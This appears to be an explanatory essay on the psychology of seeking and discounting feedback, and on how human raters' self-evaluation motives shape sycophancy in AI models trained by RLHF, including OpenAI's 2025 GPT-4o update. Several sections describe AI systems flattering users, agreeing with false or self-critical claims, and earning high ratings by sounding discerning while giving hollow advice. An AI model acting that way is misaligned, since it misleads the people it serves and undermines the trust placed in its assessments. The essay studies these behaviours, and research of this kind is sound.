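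An AI assistant that comments on a draft or a plan also lets people ask for feedback without onlookers. Someone who would never ask her manager a basic question for the third time can ask the assistant. The 1992 experiment implies that this works only if she believes nobody else will see the question. If she thinks her employer reads the conversations, her reluctance to ask should return. It may also return if colleagues look down on people who consult an AI, or if the assistant itself starts to feel like an onlooker because it converses fluently, whereas the 1992 computer only displayed or printed prepared paragraphs.

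Privacy should also change what people ask for. Questions that expose ignorance and requests for criticism of work that isn't ready to show anyone should become more common, and requests meant to impress should disappear. Moss and colleagues found in 2003 that high performers sought more positive feedback to make a good impression, which they have no reason to do with a machine. Privacy doesn't remove the ego motive, however. A writer who is afraid to learn that her report is dull can ask an assistant to check only the spelling, just as she could ask a friend.

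An AI assistant can't replace a manager for every purpose. Employees asked for feedback more often when the source was credible (a correlation of .22), and the link was stronger for having a good relationship with their manager (.43). Good relationships probably encourage questions partly by making them less embarrassing, and an assistant can match that. But people who sought more feedback also did more to build relationships at work (.53), and asking an assistant won't help with that. The new manager can ask an assistant how to organise a project plan so that her team can find it, but to learn whether her boss has noticed that they can't, she has to ask him or watch him.

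## What do people do with criticism they do not want to believe?

Suppose the new manager finally asks her boss how she is doing, and he tells her that her meetings wander and leave people unsure what to do next. She could lower her opinion of her meetings, or she could keep that opinion by deciding that he is a poor judge, demanding more proof than she would want for a compliment, forgetting the remark, or avoiding him.

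### Doubting the judge

Source derogation is lowering one's opinion of the source of unwelcome feedback instead of changing one's self-view. The source can be a test as well as a person. In Dauenheimer and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they were assertive rated the same test about three times as accurate when it gave them a good result as when it gave them a bad one.

Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people's wishes affect which memories and ways of reasoning they use. People tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. It is easier to justify dismissing a stranger who has watched someone read aloud for a few minutes than an experienced psychologist. This may be why Szumowska's participants lost their preference for confirming feedback when a psychologist contradicted them.

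In 2000 Lisa Sinclair and Kunda published a field study of students' evaluations of their university instructors and a controlled experiment, both on how people judge women and men who evaluate them. People who had received a poor evaluation from a woman thought her less competent than others thought a man who had given a similar one. People who had been praised, or had only watched someone else being praised or criticised, rated women as highly as men. Sinclair and Kunda concluded that criticised participants used a stereotype about women, which they would otherwise have left alone, to justify discounting the criticism.

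### Demanding more evidence

Motivated scepticism is the tendency to examine unwelcome information more critically than welcome information. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they can believe something they would like to be true, but whether they must believe something they would like to be false.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992 by telling students that they were being checked for an enzyme deficiency and having each put saliva on a strip of paper. As Daniel Gilbert retells the study in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, some students believed that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which meant to the first group that they were healthy and to the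 second that they were ill.

Students for whom the unchanged strip meant bad news took about half a minute longer to decide that the test was finished. About half of them retested themselves, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. The students who got bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

A student who feels well has good reason to be surprised by news that she is ill and to check it, so her checking may not be wishful thinking, even if it looks like it. To show that the wish matters, an experimenter has to find people with a preference but no strong expectation. Ditto and Lopez came closer to this in another experiment, in which participants judged a student's intelligence from a series of unflattering cards and could stop when they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science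 News, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something good to say. The participants had no evidence beforehand about how clever he was, but people often assume that likeable people are also capable, so expectation may still have played some part.

People can also be sceptical of criticism simply because it conflicts with what they already believe. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that when people evaluated arguments on public questions, they spent longer on those that contradicted their beliefs and judged them weaker. The researchers proposed that such an argument prompts people to search their memory for reasons to reject it. The new manager could do the same after hearing her boss's remark, even if she had no particular wish to be good at meetings.

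The extra scrutiny can lead to better judgements. In 1998 Ditto and several colleagues gave people a favourable or unfavourable evaluation from someone who had either been free to write what she thought or had followed instructions. People who received the unfavourable evaluation considered whether she had had a choice when they judged what she really thought of them. People who received the favourable one largely ignored this, and made the mistake of assuming that she liked them even when she had followed instructions.

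### Forgetting

People also remember criticism of themselves poorly. In 2000 Sedikides and Jeffrey Green reported experiments in which participants read 32 statements about how someone would behave. A quarter of the statements implied good qualities that most people regard as central, such as kindness and trustworthiness, and a quarter implied their opposites. The rest concerned peripheral qualities, such as modesty and not complaining, and their opposites. Half of the participants read the statements as descriptions of themselves, and half as descriptions of a stranger called Chris. After a short distraction they wrote down all the statements they could remember.

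Participants recalled fewer statements about being unkind or untrustworthy when the statements were about themselves than when they were about someone else. For other kinds of statement, it made little difference whom they described. Sedikides and Green called this mnemic neglect. They suggested that people connect a pleasant statement with what they remember about themselves, which makes it easier to recall, but avoid doing so with a threatening one. The effect disappeared when participants had very little time to read each statement, which fits this explanation because nobody had time to make the connections.

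Some statements are more memorable than others, so people might recall fewer unkind acts than kind ones because the unkind acts were duller to read about. The comparison with Chris addresses this, because people had more trouble remembering the same sentence when it was about them than when it was about Chris.

In a later study the two researchers varied how diagnostic the behaviours were. To take an invented example, abandoning a friend in an emergency reveals much more about trustworthiness than returning a borrowed pen a week late. Participants recalled criticism of themselves worse than criticism of Chris only when it was highly diagnostic. People who wanted the truth about themselves should have remembered those statements best. Jeffrey Green, Pinter and Sedikides found in 2005 that the effect also depended on participants thinking the trait could not change. This agrees with Dunning's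 finding that people protect themselves most when they can do nothing about a fault.

Another explanation of these experiments is less favorable to the theory. People also find highly diagnostic criticism of a central trait the hardest to believe about themselves. A woman who knows that she would never abandon a friend may forget being told that she would, because the statement is false, whereas the same statement about Chris is new information. However, the effect appeared even when participants only had to imagine that the statements described them, so the truth of the statements was not in question.

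In 2004, Sedikides and Jeffrey Green compared people with positive and negative self-views and concluded that people forget criticism because it is negative, not because it is inconsistent with how they see themselves. This conflicts with the research that Swann and Bosson describe, in which people with negative self-views recalled more criticism than praise. The two lines of research used different feedback and traits, and it remains unclear how people with low opinions of themselves remember criticism.

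People can still recognise criticism that they fail to recall. In 2008, Jeffrey Green, Sedikides and Gregg showed participants a list of statements and asked which ones they had read before. Participants recognised criticism of themselves as well as they recognised criticism of Chris. The new manager may not think of her boss's remark when she plans the next meeting, but she will probably recognise it if he repeats it.

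### Leaving the critic

People who can't dismiss or forget a critic can turn to other people. *Shopping for Confirmation*, a conference poster by Green, Gino and Staats (2016), reports a study of about 250 employees of a food processing company in the western United States. The employees rated themselves and one another each December from 2012 to 2014, and listed the colleagues in their network each January. They were more likely to drop a colleague from their network the next year if that colleague had rated them lower than they had rated themselves. Those whose work required them to deal with the critic tended instead to form new relationships with people who had few links to their usual group. Employees who sought new relationships this way performed worse over the following year.

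The field study can't show that the criticism caused the changes. The researchers measured criticism as the gap between a colleague's rating and the employee's own, so employees who overrated themselves counted as the most criticized. Those employees may lose relationships with colleagues for other reasons, and their performance may already have been declining when they received the low ratings. The critic, not the employee, may also have ended the relationship.

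The poster therefore adds a laboratory experiment in which 305 students each wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. A partner then rated the story two points higher or lower than the student had. Of the students whose partner rated the story lower, 56.2% wanted the partner's advice in a later trivia task, compared with 70.1% of those whose partner rated it higher. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in a hundred. Students who received the lower rating also found it more threatening, and once the analysis accounted for how threatened students felt, the rating made no further difference to whether they wanted advice.

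The poster's title is misleading on one point. The first group received flattery, which self-verification theorists would not call confirmation, because a rating two points above a student's own contradicts her self-view as much as a rating two points below it. Green and colleagues report the same result in a second experiment, where the rating equaled the student's own. That experiment compares real confirmation with criticism, but most students presumably thought reasonably well of their stories, so the confirming rating was also favorable.

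These results need more caution than most. GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four of her studies. Gino denies any misconduct, and GBH News does not link the feedback study to the findings. But *Paul Green Vita* (2020) still listed the full paper as in preparation four years after the poster, so journal reviewers had not yet checked it. Until someone else repeats the work, it is best treated as a plausible suggestion about how people respond to critical colleagues.

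### Protection or inference?

People who doubt a critic may be protecting their self-regard, but they may also be making a reasonable inference. A source that contradicts something a person firmly knows is probably unreliable, just as a thermometer that shows 35°C while snow is falling is probably faulty.

We can extend the example of the untidy student and her roommate to compare praise with criticism. Suppose again that half of all evaluators are perceptive and right 90% of the time, and the other half guess. The table shows how likely a woman should think it is that someone evaluating her public speaking is perceptive.

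| What she thinks of her speaking | Trust in an evaluator who criticises her | Trust in an evaluator who praises her |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sure that she speaks well | 34% | 60% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% |
| 80% sure that she speaks badly | 60% | 34% |

All three women want only the truth, yet the confident one derogates her critic. If inference from existing self-views fully explained this, people with negative self-views would derogate those who praise them as much as confident people derogate their critics, and undecided people would derogate nobody. If self-protection fully explained it, all three women would doubt the critic.

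In the 1987 mirror experiment, students with negative self-views doubted praise more than criticism. Self-protection can't explain why they doubted the person who praised them. This result is the best evidence for the inference account, along with the finding that people accepted the psychologist's contradictions. Students with positive self-views discounted the feedback they disagreed with by a larger margin, but they also held more extreme views of themselves, so either self-protection or inference could explain the difference.

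Other findings are harder to explain as inference. A person who thought women were worse judges would have doubted a woman's praise as well as her criticism, but Sinclair and Kunda's participants doubted only the criticism. Their finding about bystanders is less decisive, because a bystander has no firm knowledge for the evaluation to contradict. In the story experiment, ratings two points too high and two points too low should have damaged a partner's credibility about equally, yet students preferred the flattering partner. They may, however, have wanted his company without thinking him a better judge.

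The clearest way to separate the explanations is to change how threatened people feel without changing anything about the critic. Green and colleagues report that students who first had an opportunity to affirm themselves, usually by reflecting on a value or quality that matters to them, did not find the low rating threatening and kept the relationship. Affirmed students have learned nothing about their partner's judgement, so inference can't explain the change. The doubts about the poster apply here too, but Kumashiro and Sedikides found independent support in an experiment where writing about a close relationship made people more open to criticism.

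People may also underweight disagreement in general. Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, had people judge property prices, bet on their judgements, and then see another person's judgement and bet. When the other person agreed, people raised their confidence more if that person had bet heavily. When the other person disagreed, the size of that person's bet hardly mattered, although a confident opponent should worry people more than a hesitant one. The task had nothing to do with anyone's character, so the wish to protect a flattering self-view can't be the main reason for this, though people may still dislike finding that they were wrong.

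Inference and self-protection therefore probably both contribute. Inference explains why people with low opinions of themselves distrust praise, and self-protection explains why people find the same critic more credible when they feel secure.

### When the critic is a machine

People can often discredit a human critic by questioning the critic's motives. An employee may say that her boss is jealous, or wants to give her job to a friend. This is harder to do with a machine, since few people think software is jealous of them, but she can still say that it doesn't understand her work. It isn't obvious which excuse comes more easily.

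In 2022 Gizem Yalcin and three colleagues reported ten studies in which consumers learned that a human or an algorithm had accepted or rejected them, for instance after they applied for something. People reacted less positively to an acceptance when an algorithm had made it, but who made the decision mattered much less for rejections. Yalcin and colleagues explain that people find it easier to take credit for a human's favourable decision than for an algorithm's, but can easily blame outside causes for a rejection by either. On this evidence, people disparage an algorithm that rejects them about as readily as a human, but value an algorithm's approval less.

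Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found in 2023 that when an offer was worse than people had expected, they responded better if it came from an AI agent, and when it was better than expected, they preferred a human. The researchers attributed this to people seeing less selfishness in an AI's bad offer and less kindness in its good one. But a high price is not a criticism of the buyer, so a person who resents it has no self-view to defend.

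In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, online workers judged an algorithm that decided which workers would receive a qualification giving access to more tasks. They thought the algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of describing the algorithm as strongly biased against some demographic groups. A worker with a good record could reasonably take a rejection as a sign that the algorithm made mistakes, so inference may explain part of the effect. But it is harder to see how being accepted could be better evidence of fairness than a description of how the algorithm treats other people.

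Fairness is also not quite the same as trust. None of these experiments gave people the same criticism of their character or work from a machine and from a person. That comparison would show more directly whether people think worse of a machine that criticises them.

### What a rating of an evaluator measures

When people rate how good an evaluator is, their ratings reflect the evaluator's skill, how well the verdict fits their opinion of themselves, and whether the verdict was pleasant. The fit with their self-opinion lowers a critic's average rating even when every rater reasons perfectly. Suppose that seven in ten of the women in the example are 80% sure that they speak well, and the rest are 80% sure that they speak badly. Their average trust in an evaluator who criticises them would be 42%, compared with 52% for one who praises them. If many of the confident women were wrong about themselves,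 the critic would be the better judge and would still get the lower rating. The gap would be wider if the women also distrusted criticism to protect themselves.

High ratings of an evaluator are also less informative when they follow praise. Ditto's participants ignored the circumstances of a favourable evaluation, so people may rate a careless admirer and a careful one about the same. People who have just been criticised look harder for flaws, and their ratings may distinguish better between good and bad critics, although they rate both too low.

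Researchers can therefore learn more by comparing evaluators who reached the same verdict. If two people both criticise the new manager's meetings and she rates one much higher, the difference can't come from how favourable they were, though it may come from how tactful they were. Comparing her ratings of a critic and an admirer can't rule out favourability as the explanation, and it is even less informative if nobody asked her beforehand what she thought of her meetings.

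## What kind of flattery would each motive lead raters of AI answers to reward?

When someone asks an AI assistant to evaluate her work and rates the reply, she is rating her evaluator. What a system learns from her rating depends on which motive guided her.

Suppose she pastes in a job application and asks, "Is my cover letter any good?" The table shows the answer that each motive, acting alone, would lead her to prefer (the answers are invented).

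| Motive | What she would reward | Sample answer | What a system could learn to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Inflated praise | "It's excellent. They'd be lucky to have you." | Praise every letter |
| Self-verification, if she thinks the letter is weak | Agreement with her low opinion | "You're right to worry. It's flat and it undersells you." | Find fault with letters whose writers doubt them |
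| Self-verification, if she thinks the letter is strong | Agreement with her high opinion | "Yes, it's as strong as you think." | Praise letters whose writers are confident |
| Self-assessment | A specific judgement that a better or worse letter would not have received | "Your account of your last job is better than most, but any applicant could have written the opening. Overall it's average." | Sound precise, for instance by inventing a ranking |
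| Self-improvement | Criticism she can act on | "Cut the first paragraph, which repeats your CV, and open with the project you led." | Suggest easy changes whether or not they matter |

She can't easily check the answers that the last two motives favour, so training on those motives is less safe than it seems. She hasn't read the other applicants' letters, and the employer will reply weeks after she rates the answer. A system could therefore earn high ratings by sounding discerning. It could also tell her to move a paragraph when her real problem is lacking a qualification the job requires. This would be a subtler kind of flattery because it looks like honest criticism.

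### When the user criticises herself

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, which is repeating a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, which is flattering the user directly. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can do both by telling her that she is right and that she is fantastic. The two conflict only when a user makes an unflattering claim about herself, such as that a letter she wrote is hopeless.

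Some definitions of AI sycophancy fit self-enhancement better than self-verification. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, define "agreement sycophancy" as excessive mirroring of a user's positive self-image. Agreeing with a user that their letter is hopeless would not count, though it might count as "perspective sycophancy", the excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspectives or self-image, and point out that a model can do this while rejecting what the user says. For example, if a man says he thinks he did something wrong, a model can flatter him by telling him he didn't.

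Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Alignment Without Understanding* that flattery from an AI system works as it does between people, by appealing to the wish for self-enhancement. But one of their examples fits self-verification better. A student says that his whole future is ruined because he failed an exam, and the system replies that he is probably right. Self-enhancement can't explain why anyone would reward that answer. The paper offers a theory and no data, so it doesn't show whether people do reward such answers.

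People who rate chatbots seem to distinguish agreement from fawning. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), their ratings of sycophancy separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

### What the raters are asked

A developer can ask raters which answer is more accurate, which is more helpful or which they prefer. In the 1987 mirror experiment, students with negative self-views believed the critic but preferred the admirer, so they would have rewarded the critic if asked about accuracy and the admirer if asked about preference.

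The table combines the scores that Swann and colleagues reported, weighted as if a developer had collected such ratings from a group in which 70% of people had positive self-views, roughly the usual share. The last column shows how small that share would have to be for criticism to score higher.

| What students rated (possible range) | Positive self-view: praise, criticism | Negative self-view: praise, criticism | Average of the mixed group: praise, criticism | Criticism wins if positive self-views fall below |
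|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluation (5–45) | 32.45, 10.50 | 20.62, 29.22 | 28.9, 16.1 | 28% |
| Competence of the evaluator (4–36) | 26.29, 12.11 | 18.19, 22.47 | 23.9, 15.2 | 23% |
| How revealing the method was (2–18) | 13.71, 8.22 | 10.92, 12.15 | 12.9, 9.4 | 18% |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.90, 7.00 | 12.92, 10.07 | 12.9, 7.9 | Never |

On average, raters favour praise on every question, including accuracy, where students with negative self-views favoured criticism most clearly. Those students are a minority. Their preference is also weaker, so in the average for accuracy each rater with a positive self-view outweighs about two and a half with negative ones.

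These gaps can't reflect an evaluator's skill, because the researchers wrote both evaluations before any student had spoken. A developer who saw only the averages might still conclude that the flattering evaluator was more accurate.

The calculation is only an illustration. The 1987 students had either high or low self-esteem, while the 70% figure includes many people in between. People with firmer self-doubts than these students might favour criticism more strongly. Each student read one evaluation of a single trait, supposedly written by a person, whereas raters of AI answers often compare two. People may also respond differently to feedback on letters than to feedback on social confidence, because most have a less settled opinion of their letters than of themselves.

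The admirer's lead on liking was also smaller among students who judged accuracy first (2.2 points) than among those who reported their feelings first (5.6 points). A developer might therefore reduce the advantage of praise by having raters assess accuracy before they say which answer they prefer, though the admirer still led in the 1987 study.

Developers also use language models as judges, and the instructions for these judges can favour one motive, just as a question put to a human rater can. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A judge that follows this rule will reward self-verification, meaning answers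 that confirm the user's view of herself, whether that view is good or bad.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rules that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 such qualities. Models trained on the emphasising rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the suppressing rules. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked those qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. When they picked qualities at random, the effect went in both directions.

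### One reward model for everyone

Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit one reward model to them. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 70% of raters prefer an answer that praises them and 30% prefer one that criticizes them, the model scores the praise 0.85 higher, and it can't represent that the 30% wanted something else.

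Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. In their invented example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. This most harms the poorer students who need it. If a rater doesn't state her opinion of her own letter, that opinion is also hidden context.

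Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model fitted to such comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to each alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

Suppose raters can choose between lavish praise, a blunt dismissal and a mixed reply that names one strength and one fault. Forty per cent like praise best and the dismissal least, and 30% rank the three in the opposite order. The remaining 30% like the mixed reply best and are evenly divided about the other two. Praise is the most common first choice, but its Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, is about 48%, compared with 65% for the mixed reply. If 70% of raters had the first ranking and 30% the second, praise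 would win with 70%. Pooling therefore produces a compromise only when enough raters want something other than praise.

Training can turn a majority preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour by the system. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a system starts out equally likely to praise or criticise, and praise scores 0.85 higher, the system will praise 70% of the time when β is 1 and 97% when β is 4. When β is 4, the 30% of raters who preferred criticism would hardly ever receive it.

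Raters often do state their opinions, however, and the request is part of the reward model's input, so the model can learn to reward agreement with whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of the prompts, the models scored agreement higher than correction on average. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The models favoured correction on most prompts, but these questions had right answers, and a reward model has less to go on when it scores an assessment of a cover letter.

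The human comparisons show a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. It was 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The margin was larger when users made valid claims about their own actions or work (15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points), but agreement is appropriate in those cases.

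When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters in Community Alignment leaned against the more agreeable answer by 7.7 points. The other two collections had too few cases. This result may not be evidence against sycophancy, because the measure also counts agreeing with a user's self-criticism as agreement. If most of the claims were boasts, the raters preferred honesty to flattery, but if most were self-criticism, they may have preferred reassurance, as self-enhancement predicts.

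### A reward model for each user

A developer could instead adapt the reward model to each user, so that a rater's choices affect only the answers she receives. If users judged accuracy as the 1987 students did, the confident ones would receive praise and the others criticism. The average accuracy rating in the mixed group would rise to 31.5, from 28.9 when everyone receives praise. Users would be more satisfied, although the evaluations would be no more accurate. If users rewarded the evaluator they liked best, adapting the model would change nothing, because both groups preferred the one who praised them.

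If people wanted only the truth about their letters, a model that adapts to each user would have little to learn from their ratings, since a letter is equally good whoever rates it. Self-improvement is a better reason to adapt, because a school leaver and an experienced applicant need different advice. But a user's ratings may not show whether she prefers an answer because it suits her level or because it suits her opinion of herself.

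A model that adapted to each user's wish for self-verification could also be harder on people who doubt themselves than a model trained on pooled ratings. The woman who thinks her letters are weak would rate criticism highly and so receive more of it, which would give her more reason to think they are weak. Du and colleagues predict that personalised sycophancy does more harm than generic sycophancy, though their examples are of flattery. In one, a system endorses a user's plan to put all his retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency and cites his expertise in finance.

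Systems can also adapt to a user without a separate reward model if they are given a description of her before they answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on requests written to elicit agreement, and found that adding a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Ratings and choices

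Developers can ask raters to score single answers or to choose between answers, and the two methods can produce different winners because a choice doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to scores by ordinary regression learns the average score, whereas one fitted to comparisons learns the Borda count. In the 1987 example, criticism had the higher average accuracy rating only if fewer than 28% of people had positive self-views. If everyone instead chose the evaluation that their group thought more accurate, criticism would win if fewer than 50% had positive self-views. Choices would therefore give more weight to people who doubt themselves, although praise wins either way if 70% have positive self-views.

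Choosing may also bring out a different motive than rating does. Kwang and Swann's averages favoured self-enhancement when people rated how much they wanted feedback and self-verification when they chose which feedback to see. The second result may not hold for comparisons of AI answers, because people in those experiments chose which evaluation to receive, while someone comparing AI answers has already read both and felt any pleasure the flattering one gives. Raters who hurry through many comparisons may also lean towards praise, as people did in *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* when they had to choose quickly.

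Choosing which assistant to use again is closer to seeking feedback than rating answers is. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Feeling understood could reflect either self-verification or self-enhancement, because a person who thinks well of herself will feel understood by someone who praises her.

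## Does it matter whether the rater is the person the AI answer is about?

A woman who asks an AI whether her cover letter is good has a personal stake in the reply she rates. An annotator who rates the same reply doesn't, because his opinion of himself doesn't depend on her letter. People's ratings of answers to their own questions are first-person preference data, while their ratings of answers to strangers' questions are third-person preference data.

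The self-evaluation motives apply fully only when raters judge answers to their own questions about themselves. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru has no self-view at stake. An annotator rating an answer about someone else may sympathise with that person, or guess what they want to hear and reward that, but the answer does not raise, confirm or correct the annotator's opinion of himself. There is some reason to expect the two kinds of rater to differ, since people remember criticism better when it describes a stranger than when it describes them.

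### Who writes the questions?

In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected the data, report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each worker typed a message asking for help or advice, or raising any topic of interest, saw two replies, and chose the more helpful and honest one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead write that the workers judged answers as if they had written the requests.

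The workers' needs may not have been real, however. Anthropic paid them to hold conversations, favoured those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and discouraged repetition. A worker who has run out of topics may invent a cover letter, and she has little reason to mind criticism of it. At one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the habits of a few people may also have shaped much of it.

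In PRISM, too, people rated replies to their own prompts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked each person for two conversations on anything, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial. Participants wrote the opening message and rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) confirms that prompt writers also rated the replies in both PRISM and Community Alignment.

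Voters on Chatbot Arena, the public website later called LMArena, also judge answers to their own prompts. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two public collections of these votes, of 33,000 and 55,000. But people often visit the site to compare models, and someone who poses a riddle to see which model solves it isn't asking about herself.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of a deployed assistant are probably the most personal of the four kinds, because these users have usually come with their own problems rather than being paid to think of one. However, only some users bother to leave a rating.

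### How many of the questions are about the rater?

None of these sources reports what share of prompts concerns the rater's own work, conduct or character. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest. They drew up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections, kept those in which the user made at least one claim, and had a language model label what the claims were about. The last two columns of the table show the number of labelled examples divided by 50,000.

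| Collection | Examples with a claim | Of these, about the user's actions or work | Of these, about the user's view of himself or herself | Actions or work, of 50,000 | View of self, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 47.9% | 13.3% | 17% | 5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 63.9% | 9.8% | 16% | 3% |
| Community Alignment | 10,964 | 69.4% | 37.0% | 15% | 8% |

The last two columns could be too low, because the researchers may have drawn fewer than 50,000 examples and because a question such as "Is my cover letter any good?" may contain no claim. They could also be too high, because the category of actions and work includes plans and decisions. A user who mentions a trip she is planning would probably count, although few people's self-regard depends on such plans. Roughly one example in six touches on something the rater has done, made or planned, and far fewer touch on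 how raters see themselves.

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort PRISM's opening prompts by topic only, and 5.6% fell under job search. That group includes someone who can't find a job and doesn't know what to do, but also someone asking why so many vacancies go unfilled. Most prompts about abortion ask for arguments or opinions, but one participant wrote, "I need access to an abortion. Does this make me a bad person?" Her rating of the reply could reflect any of the self-motives, while a rating of a list of arguments probably reflects the rater's politics.

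### What raters reward in their own conversations

The best-known analysis of such data is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or less assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

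No single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. These raters had written the prompts, so the beliefs were usually their own. The result is therefore first-person evidence, but mostly about opinions and facts. It doesn't show whether raters rewarded answers that matched their beliefs about themselves.

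Sharma and colleagues also tested how people rate answers addressed to someone else. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

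A stranger has no stake in the user's mistake, so self-motives can't explain why some of these workers chose the agreeing answer. They were probably persuaded by it and couldn't check whether it was right. Some of the sycophancy in models could therefore come from raters' ignorance, and that part would remain even if strangers did all the rating.

Later work has mostly made the effect look smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement and counted pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately. Raters chose that answer more often than they rejected it, but the difference was only 2.3% of all pairs in HH-RLHF, 2.0% in Chatbot Arena and 0.1% in Community Alignment. They also rejected answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim more often than they chose them, by margins at least as large (2.5%, 4.1% and 0.7%), but someone who only wanted the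 truth would reject those answers too.

The researchers also labelled how open each user seemed to disagreement. Raters favoured agreeable answers more when the user was defensive or had signalled that they wanted validation. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was 21.8 points among the least open users and 13.4 among the most open. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed the same pattern. Since the user and the rater were the same person, this suggests that people who want validation reward it. But a stranger could notice the same signals in the prompt and reward validation out of tact, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the rater's own wishes caused it.

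American raters in Community Alignment leaned against the more agreeable answer by 14.2 points when they had made a debatable claim about themselves. As with unsupported claims, the interpretation depends on whether they were boasting or criticising themselves. The figure is also based on 267 pairs from only about 89 choices.

### Thumbs-up in ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Validating doubts goes beyond self-enhancement and could appeal to people who want their view of themselves confirmed, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the doubts were about the users themselves.

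The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

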